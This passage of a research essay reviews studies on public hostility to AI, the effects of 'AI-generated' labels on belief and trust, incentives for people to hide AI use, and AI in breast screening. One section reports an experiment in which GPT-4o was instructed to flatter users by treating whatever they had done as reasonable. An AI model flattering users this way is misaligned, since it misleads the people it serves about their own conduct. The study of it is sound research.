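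Changes in wording also make the polls harder to compare over time. Roser notes that Pew's 2021 question described "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition, while its recent question only mentions AI. Concern rose by 15 points between the 2021 and 2026 surveys, and some of that rise could come from the new wording.

### When one system fails

People also appear to treat AI as one thing when a system fails. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants on failures in public services, such as errors in allocating government benefits. Participants learned that either an AI system or a person had failed, then judged a different AI system or a different person doing that kind of work. They generalised the failure from one AI system to another more than from one person to another.

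Longoni and colleagues attribute this to how similar people think the members of each group are. People know that officials differ, so they infer little about other officials from one bad one. They see AI systems as much more alike. The researchers distinguish this from a general aversion to algorithms because it concerns how far people generalize from bad news about one system, not how much they liked AI to begin with. Someone who likes AI could still dismiss a second system after reading about the first.

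In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied misconduct instead of incompetence. In their first experiment, 720 people read about a chatbot or a human assistant that either did or did not behave immorally. Immoral behaviour lowered participants' moral opinion of that assistant and of its whole group (all chatbots or all human assistants). The effect was about as strong for humans as for AI. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the researchers gave the assistant a name and described it only as an AI or a human. This time, immoral behaviour lowered participants' moral opinion of other AIs but not of other humans.

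The double standard appeared in only one of these two experiments, so the evidence for it is somewhat mixed. Blame spread from one AI to others in both experiments, and Longoni and colleagues found something similar with a different kind of failure.

Such generalising is sometimes reasonable. If two hospitals run the same triage model, an error at one is strong evidence about the other, whereas a tired nurse's error is not evidence about a nurse in another city. Many AI products depend on a few companies' models, so people who see AI systems as alike are partly right. How much one system's failure should count against another depends on whether they share a developer, a model and a task. A label that says only "uses AI" includes none of this information, so someone who has read about a chatbot that encouraged self-harm can't tell from the label on a hearing aid that the two have almost nothing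 in common.

When people judge AI as one thing, careful developers lose customers because of failures they did not cause. A developer may also suffer less than it should for its own failures, since its competitors share the damage to its reputation, much as sellers in Akerlof's account share the credit for good quality. Labels that named the developer or the model would let people direct their distrust more accurately.

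### Objections that aren't about safety

Much of the hostility to AI has little to do with whether a product will injure or mislead its user. In the Bentley-Gallup survey reported by Semafor, nearly eight in ten US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, while 6 per cent expected it to add some. Only 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

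Energy is another common worry. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI and 21 per cent named job losses. Opinion on the environment was more divided in Ipsos's 32-country survey, where 49 per cent thought AI's potential benefits outweighed its environmental costs and 39 per cent disagreed.

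Others object to who gains from AI. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, which found that Americans expect high earners and technology giants to benefit while low-paid workers are at risk. Some writers and readers want books to have human authors, and some people fear that AI will make everyone duller. When Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words, the most common answer was that AI weakens human skills and connections (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025).

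A "made with AI" label can give people with these objections exactly the information they want. Like the reader who refuses AI-written novels to support novelists, they are not misjudging risk. Any count of "irrational" refusals that includes them is too high, and a rule that replaced process labels with warnings of harm would take away information they use.

Even so, a bare label is most useful to those who want to keep their money from the AI industry altogether. Someone who cares about electricity learns much less from it, because it covers both noise reduction on a phone and generating a long video, which uses far more power. A person worried about jobs would want to know whether the software replaced an illustrator or helped one remove dust from a scan. The label is too broad for these purposes, much as it is too broad for judging safety.

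Reasonable objections to AI can still reduce safety. Suppose that a tenth of patients refuse all medical AI because they want to protect nurses' jobs. Their refusal reduces the use of the best systems along with the worst, just as it would if they had misjudged the danger. Whether more of them come to harm depends on the care they get instead. Better information about error rates might persuade patients who overestimate the risk, but it gives no reason to reconsider to those who want to protect nurses' jobs.

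### What people dislike and use anyway

More than a billion people now use AI, including many in the countries where opinion of it is worst. About a quarter of US adults use a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In Britain, the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found in 2025/2026 that 56 per cent of adults have used AI that produces text or speech. Quinnipiac's pollsters reported that Americans are using AI more while their views of it sour.

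The same pattern appears across countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". This doesn't mean that using AI makes people afraid of it, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, such as how many people have office jobs that AI might take over.

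Some adults are willing to use AI despite being concerned about it, so the public does not split cleanly into enthusiasts who would use it and critics who would not. In Pew's 2025 survey, 73 per cent of adults would let AI help them at least a little with daily tasks, and 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about it. Those shares add up to 123 per cent, so at least 23 per cent of adults must belong to both groups. Ipsos likewise found that the same people often feel both excited and nervous about AI.

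Some use of AI isn't voluntary. In Pew's survey, 57 per cent said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 61 per cent wanted more control.

Where people have a choice, they seem to be selective about what they use AI for. In the British survey, a third had used a general-purpose chatbot to search for answers or recommendations and 21 per cent had used one for everyday tasks such as emails, but only 8 per cent had asked one about matters such as tax or a legal dispute. Part of the difference is that people need help with legal disputes less often than with emails. But 39 per cent of all respondents also said they would not want a chatbot's help with a job application, and many of them presumably use one for something else.

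## Do AI labels help people tell reliable content from unreliable content?

Online content offers the most direct test of whether AI labels help people tell reliable from unreliable, because fact-checkers can usually establish whether a headline is true, while it is hard to establish which of two triage systems is safer. Researchers show people a mix of true and false items, label some of them, and compare what people believe with and without the labels.

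A useful label widens the gap in belief between true and false items. Suppose readers rate the accuracy of true headlines at 60 out of 100 on average and false ones at 40, a gap of 20. If a label lowers the rating of false headlines to 30 and doesn't change the rating of true ones, the gap grows to 30. Another label might lower both ratings by 10, to 50 and 30. Readers would then believe false headlines less, but they would be no better at telling them from true ones. A study that includes only false headlines can't show which of these happened, because their rating falls to 30 in both cases.

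A label that makes people suspicious of everything that carries it can still reduce mistakes overall if most of those items are false, but it increases them if most are true.

### True and false headlines lose alike

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The first used 16 news stories, half of them true. Each story had one headline by a person and one by ChatGPT, and each participant saw only one of the two. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones on a six-point scale.

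The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the accuracy ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, so the gap between their ratings barely changed. A label reading "False" lowered the ratings of false headlines by 0.58 points without significantly affecting those of true ones, which would widen the gap to about 1.9 points.

Labeling human-written headlines as AI by mistake lowered their ratings about as much as labeling ChatGPT's did, so people were reacting to the label and not to the writing. When no headline had a label, people rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals.

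Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment to find out why the label had this effect. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant AI had polished a journalist's text, others that it had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and others that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label had no significant effect in the first two groups. In the third, its negative effect was about as large as among people who read no definition. They conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise.

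This is evidence against a simple hostility to the word "AI", since the word had no measurable negative effect once people knew how little AI had done. But participants had to answer a question about the definition and reread it before they saw any headlines, and few people study a platform's labels that closely.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, ran an experiment with a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better than the paid online volunteers in most of these studies. Participants read an article about universal basic income in the style of the BBC's website. A line crediting ChatGPT lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, about 4 per cent of the scale's range, which is similar to the penalty in the headline experiment. The penalty was smaller among people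 who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so it may shrink as the technology becomes familiar. Because the experiment used only one article, it can't show whether readers became better or worse at separating true from false.

### When the picture is AI and the claim is true

Labeling an image as AI-generated doesn't show whether the claim it illustrates is true, because AI-generated images can illustrate true claims and real photographs can illustrate false ones. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, tested all four combinations on 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each participant judged 24 social media posts, six of each kind. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and the last saw labels that were wrong for a third of the images. The table compares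 the first group with the other two combined.

| Post | AI label? | Correct judgements when the feed has labels |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Usually | More (84.9%, up from 82.1%) |
| True claim, AI image | Usually | Fewer |
| False claim, human-made image | Seldom | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made image | Seldom | No significant change |

Labels helped with one kind of post and hurt with two. To combine the results, the researchers used a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, called d′ ("d-prime"):

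d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the share of true claims a person judges true, FA is the share of false claims they judge true, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Somebody who accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones scores 1.68. Somebody who accepts half of each scores zero, as does somebody who accepts a tenth of each, because being more suspicious of all claims does not raise the score.

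The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. People accepted 28 per cent of false claims either way, but the share of true claims they accepted fell from 43 to 41 per cent. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it is weak evidence that labels make people worse judges. The result is much better evidence that labels don't noticeably improve people's judgement.

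The researchers designed this experiment so that half of the AI images illustrated true claims. The label therefore didn't help readers judge whether a claim was true, and an ideal reader would have ignored it. It might help on a real platform. The researchers took their posts from fact-checking sites and couldn't find enough true ones with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. This shortage might mean that AI images usually accompany false claims, or only that fact-checkers seldom write about true ones. If the first explanation is right, some of the suspicion that counted as a mistake in the experiment would be sensible in an ordinary feed.

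*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a larger pair of experiments with 11,044 people, also found that labels on AI images reduced belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. Still, in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 76 per cent of participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

### When false posts gained

In a spring 2024 experiment, 433 people in China rated eight posts on food safety and disease prevention, written in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight, four from correct scientific explanations and four from rumours that a national fact-checking site had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that a detector had identified it as AI-generated.

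The notice lowered the credibility of correct posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. The researchers' other main coefficient, 0.92, appears to be the interaction between the notice and a post's accuracy. If so, the notice raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7 points and narrowed the gap between correct and false posts by 0.92 points, a far larger reduction than any of the Western studies found.

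The researchers suggest their participants saw AI as objective, which helped posts that sounded factual, but also as cold, which hurt careful explanations. They link this to China's more favourable public attitudes to AI. If they are right, the notice should have helped false posts less among people who disliked AI. It did for posts about food but not for posts about disease. Correct posts on both topics lost more credibility among people with more negative attitudes to AI.

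The red notice may simply have distracted people or left them unsure what to think, pushing scores for both correct and false posts towards the middle of the scale. After a pilot test, the researchers had kept correct posts that scored above 3.5 and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so the correct posts had more room to fall and the false ones more room to rise. The rise for false posts is based on only four posts and has not appeared elsewhere, so it needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that AI labels make falsehoods more believable. The fall for correct posts is easier to accept because it matches the other experiments.

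### Warning of harm

If "AI-generated" is too blunt, a label could instead warn that an item might mislead. Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two approaches in late 2023, in experiments with 3,223 and 4,356 Americans. Each person saw one post, with or without a label, and said how likely they were to share it or respond to it in other ways. After an unrelated task, they rated their belief in the post's claim. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan ran a similar comparison in April 2025 (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*), asking 877 German Instagram users whether the events in 12 pictures had really happened.

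| Experiment | Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, Experiment 1 | "AI-generated" | −0.14 |
| | "False" | −0.23 |
| | "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Edited or altered, and could mislead | −0.28 |
| | AI-generated, and could mislead | −0.34 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | "AI-generated" | −0.27 |
| | "Misleading" | −0.28 |

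In the first American experiment, the label "manipulated" reduced belief about twice as much as "AI-generated". The largest drop came from a label in the second experiment that combined both cues. Its effect was roughly the sum of the two cues' separate effects, with no sign that either cue strengthened the other.

Every image in the American experiments was misleading, so the experiments can't show which labels help people tell misleading images from reliable ones. The label "manipulated" could help on a real platform if moderators put it only on deceptive images. If they also put it on reliable images, it might make people doubt those images more than "AI-generated" would.

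Both groups in the German experiment learned that AI was involved, because the small print under "Misleading" included a note that the post contained AI-generated media. The experiment therefore compared a process label with a hybrid, and the harm-based part may have added little. Its result doesn't show that wording makes no difference.

The question in the German experiment also suited a process label unusually well, because it was about how the content was made. An AI-generated picture of a boxer holding a flag in the ring is no evidence that he held one, so the label "AI-generated" is very useful for judging whether a camera recorded the event. It is much less useful for judging whether a headline, a health tip or a caption is true.

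### What happens to items without a label

Platforms can't find all AI content, so some of it will always appear without a label. Readers may then trust an item because it has no label. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues described this effect for fact-checkers' warnings on news and called it the implied truth effect. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, belief in items without a warning rose about a third as much as belief in items with a warning fell.

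The German experiment found a smaller effect for AI labels. Participants who had seen labels on some pictures rated the unlabeled ones 0.057 standard deviations more authentic, about a fifth the size of a label's direct effect.

Part of that rise may be justified. Six of the 12 pictures were AI-generated and the labelled groups saw labels on three of them, so six of the nine unlabelled pictures were real. Someone who knew these proportions should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled picture was real from 50 to 67 per cent. Participants didn't know the proportions, but they were right to treat a missing label as some evidence that a picture was real. Real photographs also seemed to gain more than the unlabelled AI ones, although the study was too small to confirm the difference.

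A missing AI label is not evidence that a claim is true. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, half of the posts with human-made images contained false claims, and people in the groups with labels believed more of those claims than people who saw no labels. An old flood photograph captioned as this week's news is a familiar kind of deception. AI labels may lead people to overlook it, either because they read a missing label as approval or because they are busy looking for AI.

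Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on headlines without labels. But the results of their second experiment are compatible with a rise of up to 0.11 points on the six-point scale, or 0.022 on the German team's scale from 0 to 1. That is slightly more than the 0.019 the German team found, so the two results don't really conflict. Any spillover is probably small, but it could still matter on a platform where most false posts contain no AI-generated content.

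Wrong labels are a related problem, because people often can't check them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. Their brain responses varied with the label but didn't clearly differ between real and AI-generated faces. If a picture gives people little evidence of whether it is real, they have little reason to reject a wrong label.

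### Why a mixture makes people suspicious

The penalty also depends on what surrounds the labelled item. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts and said that either AI or the hosts had written them. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), people trusted the hosts about equally whether all the profiles were supposedly written by AI or all by humans. Trust in the "AI" profiles fell only when people saw both kinds together, which Jakesch's team called the Replicant Effect. Humans had actually written all the profiles, as Mitrevska and colleagues point out.

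A plausible reason is that people compare the hosts. When every profile has the same label, people can judge hosts only by what the profiles contain. When the labels are mixed, they are an easy way to tell hosts apart, and people may wonder why one host used AI when another took the trouble to write. The pattern is weaker for news headlines. Altay and Gilardi cite a 2022 study by Longoni and others in which the AI label lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 points when they saw both "AI" and "human" labels.

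*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) uses the term more loosely, for any loss of trust when people suspect that AI was involved, and cites examples from chats, online dating and email. This looser sense obscures the original finding that an AI label can be almost harmless when everything has one. On most platforms, people will see a mixture of labeled and unlabeled content for a long time.

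*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people treat personal messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. This label also makes people distinguish less between senders, but that is reasonable here, because you learn less about a friend from a graceful apology if software may have chosen the words.

### Changing opinions without changing influence

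Some experiments find no penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a very short story with a human byline, an AI byline or no byline, and found that the byline had no reliable effect on enjoyment, creativity, originality or willingness to recommend the story. But each group had only about 85 people, so the experiment would probably have missed effects as small as those found for news. People who liked AI were more willing to recommend the stories with an AI byline, so the average may hide opposite reactions among readers.

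The evidence on persuasion is stronger. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after they read a message in favour of it. GPT-4o wrote the messages. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

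The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, changing support by an estimated 0.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed only a little under a fifth of the persuasive effect. It also didn't significantly change ratings of accuracy or willingness to share the message. About 95 per cent of participants who saw the label believed it, so they hadn't overlooked it. Older people, however, were less persuaded by an AI author than by a human one.

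The word "expert" may have offset a penalty that a plain "AI-generated" label would have caused. Few people had firm views on the policies, and the messages also relied more on evidence than on personal stories, which readers might find odder coming from a machine. But the British experiment on basic income, which used a plain label, had a similar result. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy and people's interest in the policy, but not their support for it. Similarly, Clark and Lewandowsky found in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that deepfakes still influenced viewers despite a warning.

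Labels may affect engagement with posts more than they affect persuasion, although the evidence is mixed. In Wittenberg and colleagues' study, the label "AI-generated" had little effect on what participants said they would share or like. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms apply European labelling rules, cites newer studies in which engagement with labelled posts fell. It notes that this could discourage people from disclosing their use of AI. Labels would then appear mostly on the work of creators who are honest about using it.

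The experiment closest to the use of an AI product involved a flattering chatbot. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their own lives with a version of GPT-4o under instructions to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. A quarter of them saw no banner above the chat. The others saw one of three:

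- a plain notice, "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with a statement that this harms relationships and well-being.

The plain notice had no detectable effect on any outcome measured, which is unsurprising, since people who sign up to talk to a chatbot presumably know it is one. The two specific warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their sense of its objectivity, and their intention to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations.

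Neither specific warning reliably changed the flattery's effect on people. Those who saw a warning were about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as those who saw no banner. Either warning may still have a small benefit, since the results are compatible with a reduction in certainty of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. People can still enjoy flattery they recognise, and the warnings did not make them feel any less understood.

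### From posts to products

People probably assume full automation when products are labeled as AI, as they do with headlines. A patient who reads that a hospital "uses AI" for triage may imagine software making the decision alone, when a nurse actually sees its score and decides. Mentioning the nurse might remove much of the penalty, as the definitions did for headlines. But the patient might still not learn much about the risk, since a busy nurse may approve whatever the software suggests.

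A label could influence people more on products than on posts, because buyers have less other information to judge by. Participants in the headline experiments could already tell true from false to some extent, using what they knew about the world. Someone comparing two symptom checkers has little such knowledge to help them judge which one misses more emergencies. People do seem to consider the stakes, though. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), people examined AI-generated images more sceptically when the subject was high-stakes. More detailed labels seemed clearer and more trustworthy, and they did not reduce engagement.

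The Replicant Effect suggests that the penalty for an AI label depends on whether similar products have one too. The label may hurt a translation app when the app beside it has none, but hardly at all once every translation app has one. Customers may also assume that the app without a label is safer, when it might just use older software that makes more mistakes.

Other differences make the size of any effect hard to predict. Participants lost nothing by believing or rejecting the items they judged, whereas someone who gives up a useful product loses its benefits, and so might put up with a label they dislike. Most of these experiments, like those on purchase intentions, took place when fewer people had used AI.

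The chatbot study asked people whether they would return, which is something like a measure of adoption. The specific warnings made them less willing to return, while the plain AI notice did not. If only flattering chatbots had to carry such a warning, some users might move to more candid ones, but the study didn't test this because everyone talked to the same flattering chatbot. The warnings did so little for people during the conversation that they would probably protect users mainly by persuading them to go elsewhere.

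## Does hostility to AI shift adoption toward riskier systems?

A label that people dislike can reduce AI use without changing which AI systems they choose, as the logit model showed earlier. Hostility raises the share of riskier systems only if those systems avoid it. Their developers might hide the AI or sell similar software under another name. Hostility could also do harm without changing that share, if people who turn AI down use something more dangerous instead. There is fairly strong evidence that dislike of AI gives people a reason to hide it, but no published study seems to have measured whether it raises the share of riskier systems in use.

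### The price of admitting it

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people and companies that admitted to using AI consistently earned less trust than those that didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants, and that students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. It also reports that investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when their ads disclosed AI use, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it.

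Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so people don't seem to excuse someone who admits to using AI only because a rule requires it. Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use. A designer who says nothing therefore keeps her client's full trust unless someone exposes her, in which case she loses more than if she had told the client herself.

Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked its output. In the headline experiments, by contrast, the label had no significant effect once readers knew that AI had only polished a journalist's text. This may be because those readers judged the accuracy of a headline, while Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in a person. They attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, according to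 the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025).

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles that had no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure, or a detailed account of how journalists had used AI. It concluded that only some disclosures reduce trust. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version.

In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people an email or social media post about remote work and told them that the sender had written it alone, with AI's help or entirely with AI. Participants thought it was important to disclose AI use, but they found messages less trustworthy and less authentic when told that AI was involved. The researchers warn that this rewards people for not disclosing their use of AI.

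Advertisers who disclose AI use lose clicks as well as trust, and the lost clicks are stronger evidence because they show what people do. Patil and Rice analysed eight studies, some with data from Meta, and found that disclosing AI lowered an ad's click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points, according to MediaCat UK's *AI disclosure*. That would be about a fifth of the clicks if the rate without disclosure were 10 per cent, but nearly half if it were 5 per cent. In another field test, disclosure cut the click-through rate by about 31.5 per cent in relative terms, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a third test, involving more than 1.8 million consumers, which found fewer clicks and video plays when an influencer's AI identity was public.

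These losses seem to have little to do with danger. In Patil and Rice's research, the label hurt ads for handmade products more than ads that emphasised the efficiency of machines. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) found that engagement fell on TikTok because people felt less connected to creators who seemed to have made less effort. A handmade candle is no more dangerous than a factory-made one, so an advertiser who hides AI to protect its sales isn't necessarily hiding a risk.

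### When hiding pays

Whether to hide AI depends on how much people discount labelled work, how likely the creator is to be caught, and what happens then. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, combine these in a model of a platform such as YouTube. Human-made content has a value of 1 to viewers and AI content has a value of v. If a creator labels AI content, viewers see only a fraction f of its value, so she gets

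value if disclosed = f × v

If she hides the AI, the platform's detector catches her with probability β. Viewers then apply both the ordinary discount f and a further discount k for the concealment, and the platform imposes a penalty p. If the detector misses her, viewers see the full value. On average she gets

value if hidden = (1 − β) × v + β × (f × k × v − p)

Hiding is better than disclosing when the second value is larger, which is when

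f < [(1 − β) × v − β × p] ÷ [v × (1 − β × k)]

In their figures, Wu and colleagues use a detector that is right 60 per cent of the time (β = 0.6) and a further discount that leaves 80 per cent of the remaining value (k = 0.8). Without a penalty, the cutoff for f, the share of value that work keeps when labelled as AI, is 0.77. A creator therefore does better to hide her use of AI whenever the label would reduce the value of her work by more than 23 per cent, even though she will probably be caught.

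She can also avoid AI altogether. The table shows her profit from each choice if the platform takes 30 per cent of revenue and human-made content costs 0.5 to make, as in the paper's figures. The table also uses two illustrative assumptions, that AI content is a fifth better than human-made content and that it costs half as much.

| Value viewers still see in labelled AI content | Profit without AI | Profit from hidden AI | Profit from disclosed AI |
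|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.17 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Creators with the most hostile audiences don't use AI, those with the most tolerant audiences disclose that they use it, and those in between hide that they use it. In this example, a penalty of 0.25 would stop all hiding, but the creator in the middle row would then stop using AI, and her viewers would get worse content.

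The platform may not want to penalize hidden AI use, because labels reduce the revenue it takes a share of. In the model, the platform punishes hiding it severely while AI content is poor and stops once AI content is very good. Compulsory disclosure raises average content quality only if AI content is worse than human-made content.

### Are those who hide more dangerous?

Hiding AI use makes the mix of adopted systems riskier only if the makers of riskier systems hide it more often. Neither the model nor the trust experiments can show whether they do. All AI content in the model has the same quality, so creators who hide it differ from those who disclose it only in their audiences. The trust experiments measured how people react to disclosure, not which users of AI choose to disclose it.

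Under the formula, a seller with no reputation to lose and no penalty to fear (k = 1 and p = 0) has a cutoff of 1, so it should hide AI whenever the label would reduce the product's value at all. A seller whose product would become worthless if the seller were caught (k = 0) has a cutoff of 0.4, so it should hide AI only if the label would remove more than 60 per cent of the product's value. If sellers with little to lose also do less testing, the safer products will carry more of the labels. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

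Sellers of dangerous products may also be more likely to be caught hiding their use of AI, because an injured customer's lawyer will ask how the product works, while nobody investigates a product that causes no trouble. If the chance of being caught rises from 60 to 90 per cent, the cutoff in the first example falls from 0.77 to 0.36, and far fewer sellers should hide their use of AI, though this deters only sellers whose products fail in ways people can trace.

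In some markets, almost nobody says whether they used AI. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether it contained AI text. A detector run on the full texts indicated that AI had probably written more than a quarter of the text in 20 per cent of the books. These books made up 12.1 per cent of sales up to 90 days after release. Their share of all sales in the sample grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026.

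These books had no AI labels, so a label penalty can't explain their lower average sales, though weaker writing or less promotion could. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite work by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that books flagged as AI also received lower ratings. The undisclosed AI books may therefore be worse than human-written ones, but the sample has no openly AI-written books to compare them with. A bad novel is also very different from a dangerous product. A similar study of health guides, with experts checking the advice, would provide much better evidence about risk.

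### Other names and "human-made" marks

Developers can also avoid the penalty without hiding anything by choosing another term. As described earlier, people judged the same decision-making system differently when researchers called it an algorithm or a computer program. If the safer of two systems is called AI and the riskier one isn't, only the safer one bears the penalty, which was the most harmful case in the logit example.

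The unevenness could just as easily favor safer products. A careless startup may market its chatbot as "AI" to attract investors, while a careful medical company sells its product as "decision support". The penalty would then fall on the riskier product. Nobody seems to have compared the failure rates of products marketed as AI with those of similar products that aren't, so we can't say which case is more common.

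A "human-made" or "AI-free" mark divides products in the same way, but it labels the ones without AI. Like the non-GMO label in Vermont, it may mostly serve people who had already decided what to avoid. But buyers who take it as a sign of safety might choose a symptom questionnaire last updated in 2009 over a well-tested AI symptom checker.

In *The Cost of Transparency*, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) compare the labels "human made", "AI assisted" and "AI generated" on ads, and report that labels implying more automation harm people's attitudes more. A company that honestly states how much it automates could therefore lose more than one that describes the same process vaguely.

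People sometimes suspect AI use even when a product carries no label. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analysed 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that 4.4 per cent of the reviewers suspected that AI had written the book. The figure was 5.7 per cent for gardening books and no more than 6 per cent in any other category except books about generative AI, where it was 35.1 per cent. That last figure comes from only 13 of 37 reviews, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

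Some of this suspicion was well founded, as several reviewers of the same book sometimes gave independent evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who didn't seem to exist. Other reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult for formulaic writing. Complaints about shallow content and poor presentation were also more common in reviews that mentioned suspected AI use than in other critical reviews. If readers mostly suspect AI when a book is bad, their suspicion helps other buyers avoid bad books, whether or not AI wrote them.

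Suspicion is less helpful when it comes from the book's subject. A careful human author of a chatbot guide may face more suspicion than a careless one who writes about roses. A "human-made" mark could protect the careful author, but as more books carry it, readers may become more suspicious of books without it. That would hurt human authors who never applied for the mark as well as authors who used AI. The reviews don't measure how much any of this affects sales. The book with the highest rate of suspicion still averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

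### Breast screening

Breast screening is a good case for studying what people get instead when they refuse AI, because researchers have measured both how well AI works and how many women refuse it. In many national programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. AI can check their work, replace one of them or select the mammograms that both should read.

The best evidence on safety comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the main results.

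| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening missed and doctors found later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening also found 29 per cent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The university's headline claim of "fewer missed cancer cases" is less certain. The rates in the table imply about 82 missed cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial does show that AI-supported screening missed at most slightly more cancers than screening by two radiologists. The share of cancers caught rose mostly because screening found extra cancers, some of which might never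 have made the woman ill.

A woman who chooses two radiologists over AI gives up a modest benefit, while one who stops going to screening because of AI gives up a much larger one. It therefore matters a great deal which choice women who are hostile to AI make.

Surveys suggest many people might avoid screening that uses AI. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 people in Australia to choose between pairs of imaginary screening programmes and say whether they would take part in the one they chose. They classed 42 per cent of the sample as averse to AI, and predicted that introducing AI in ways people disliked could cut participation by up to 22 per cent.

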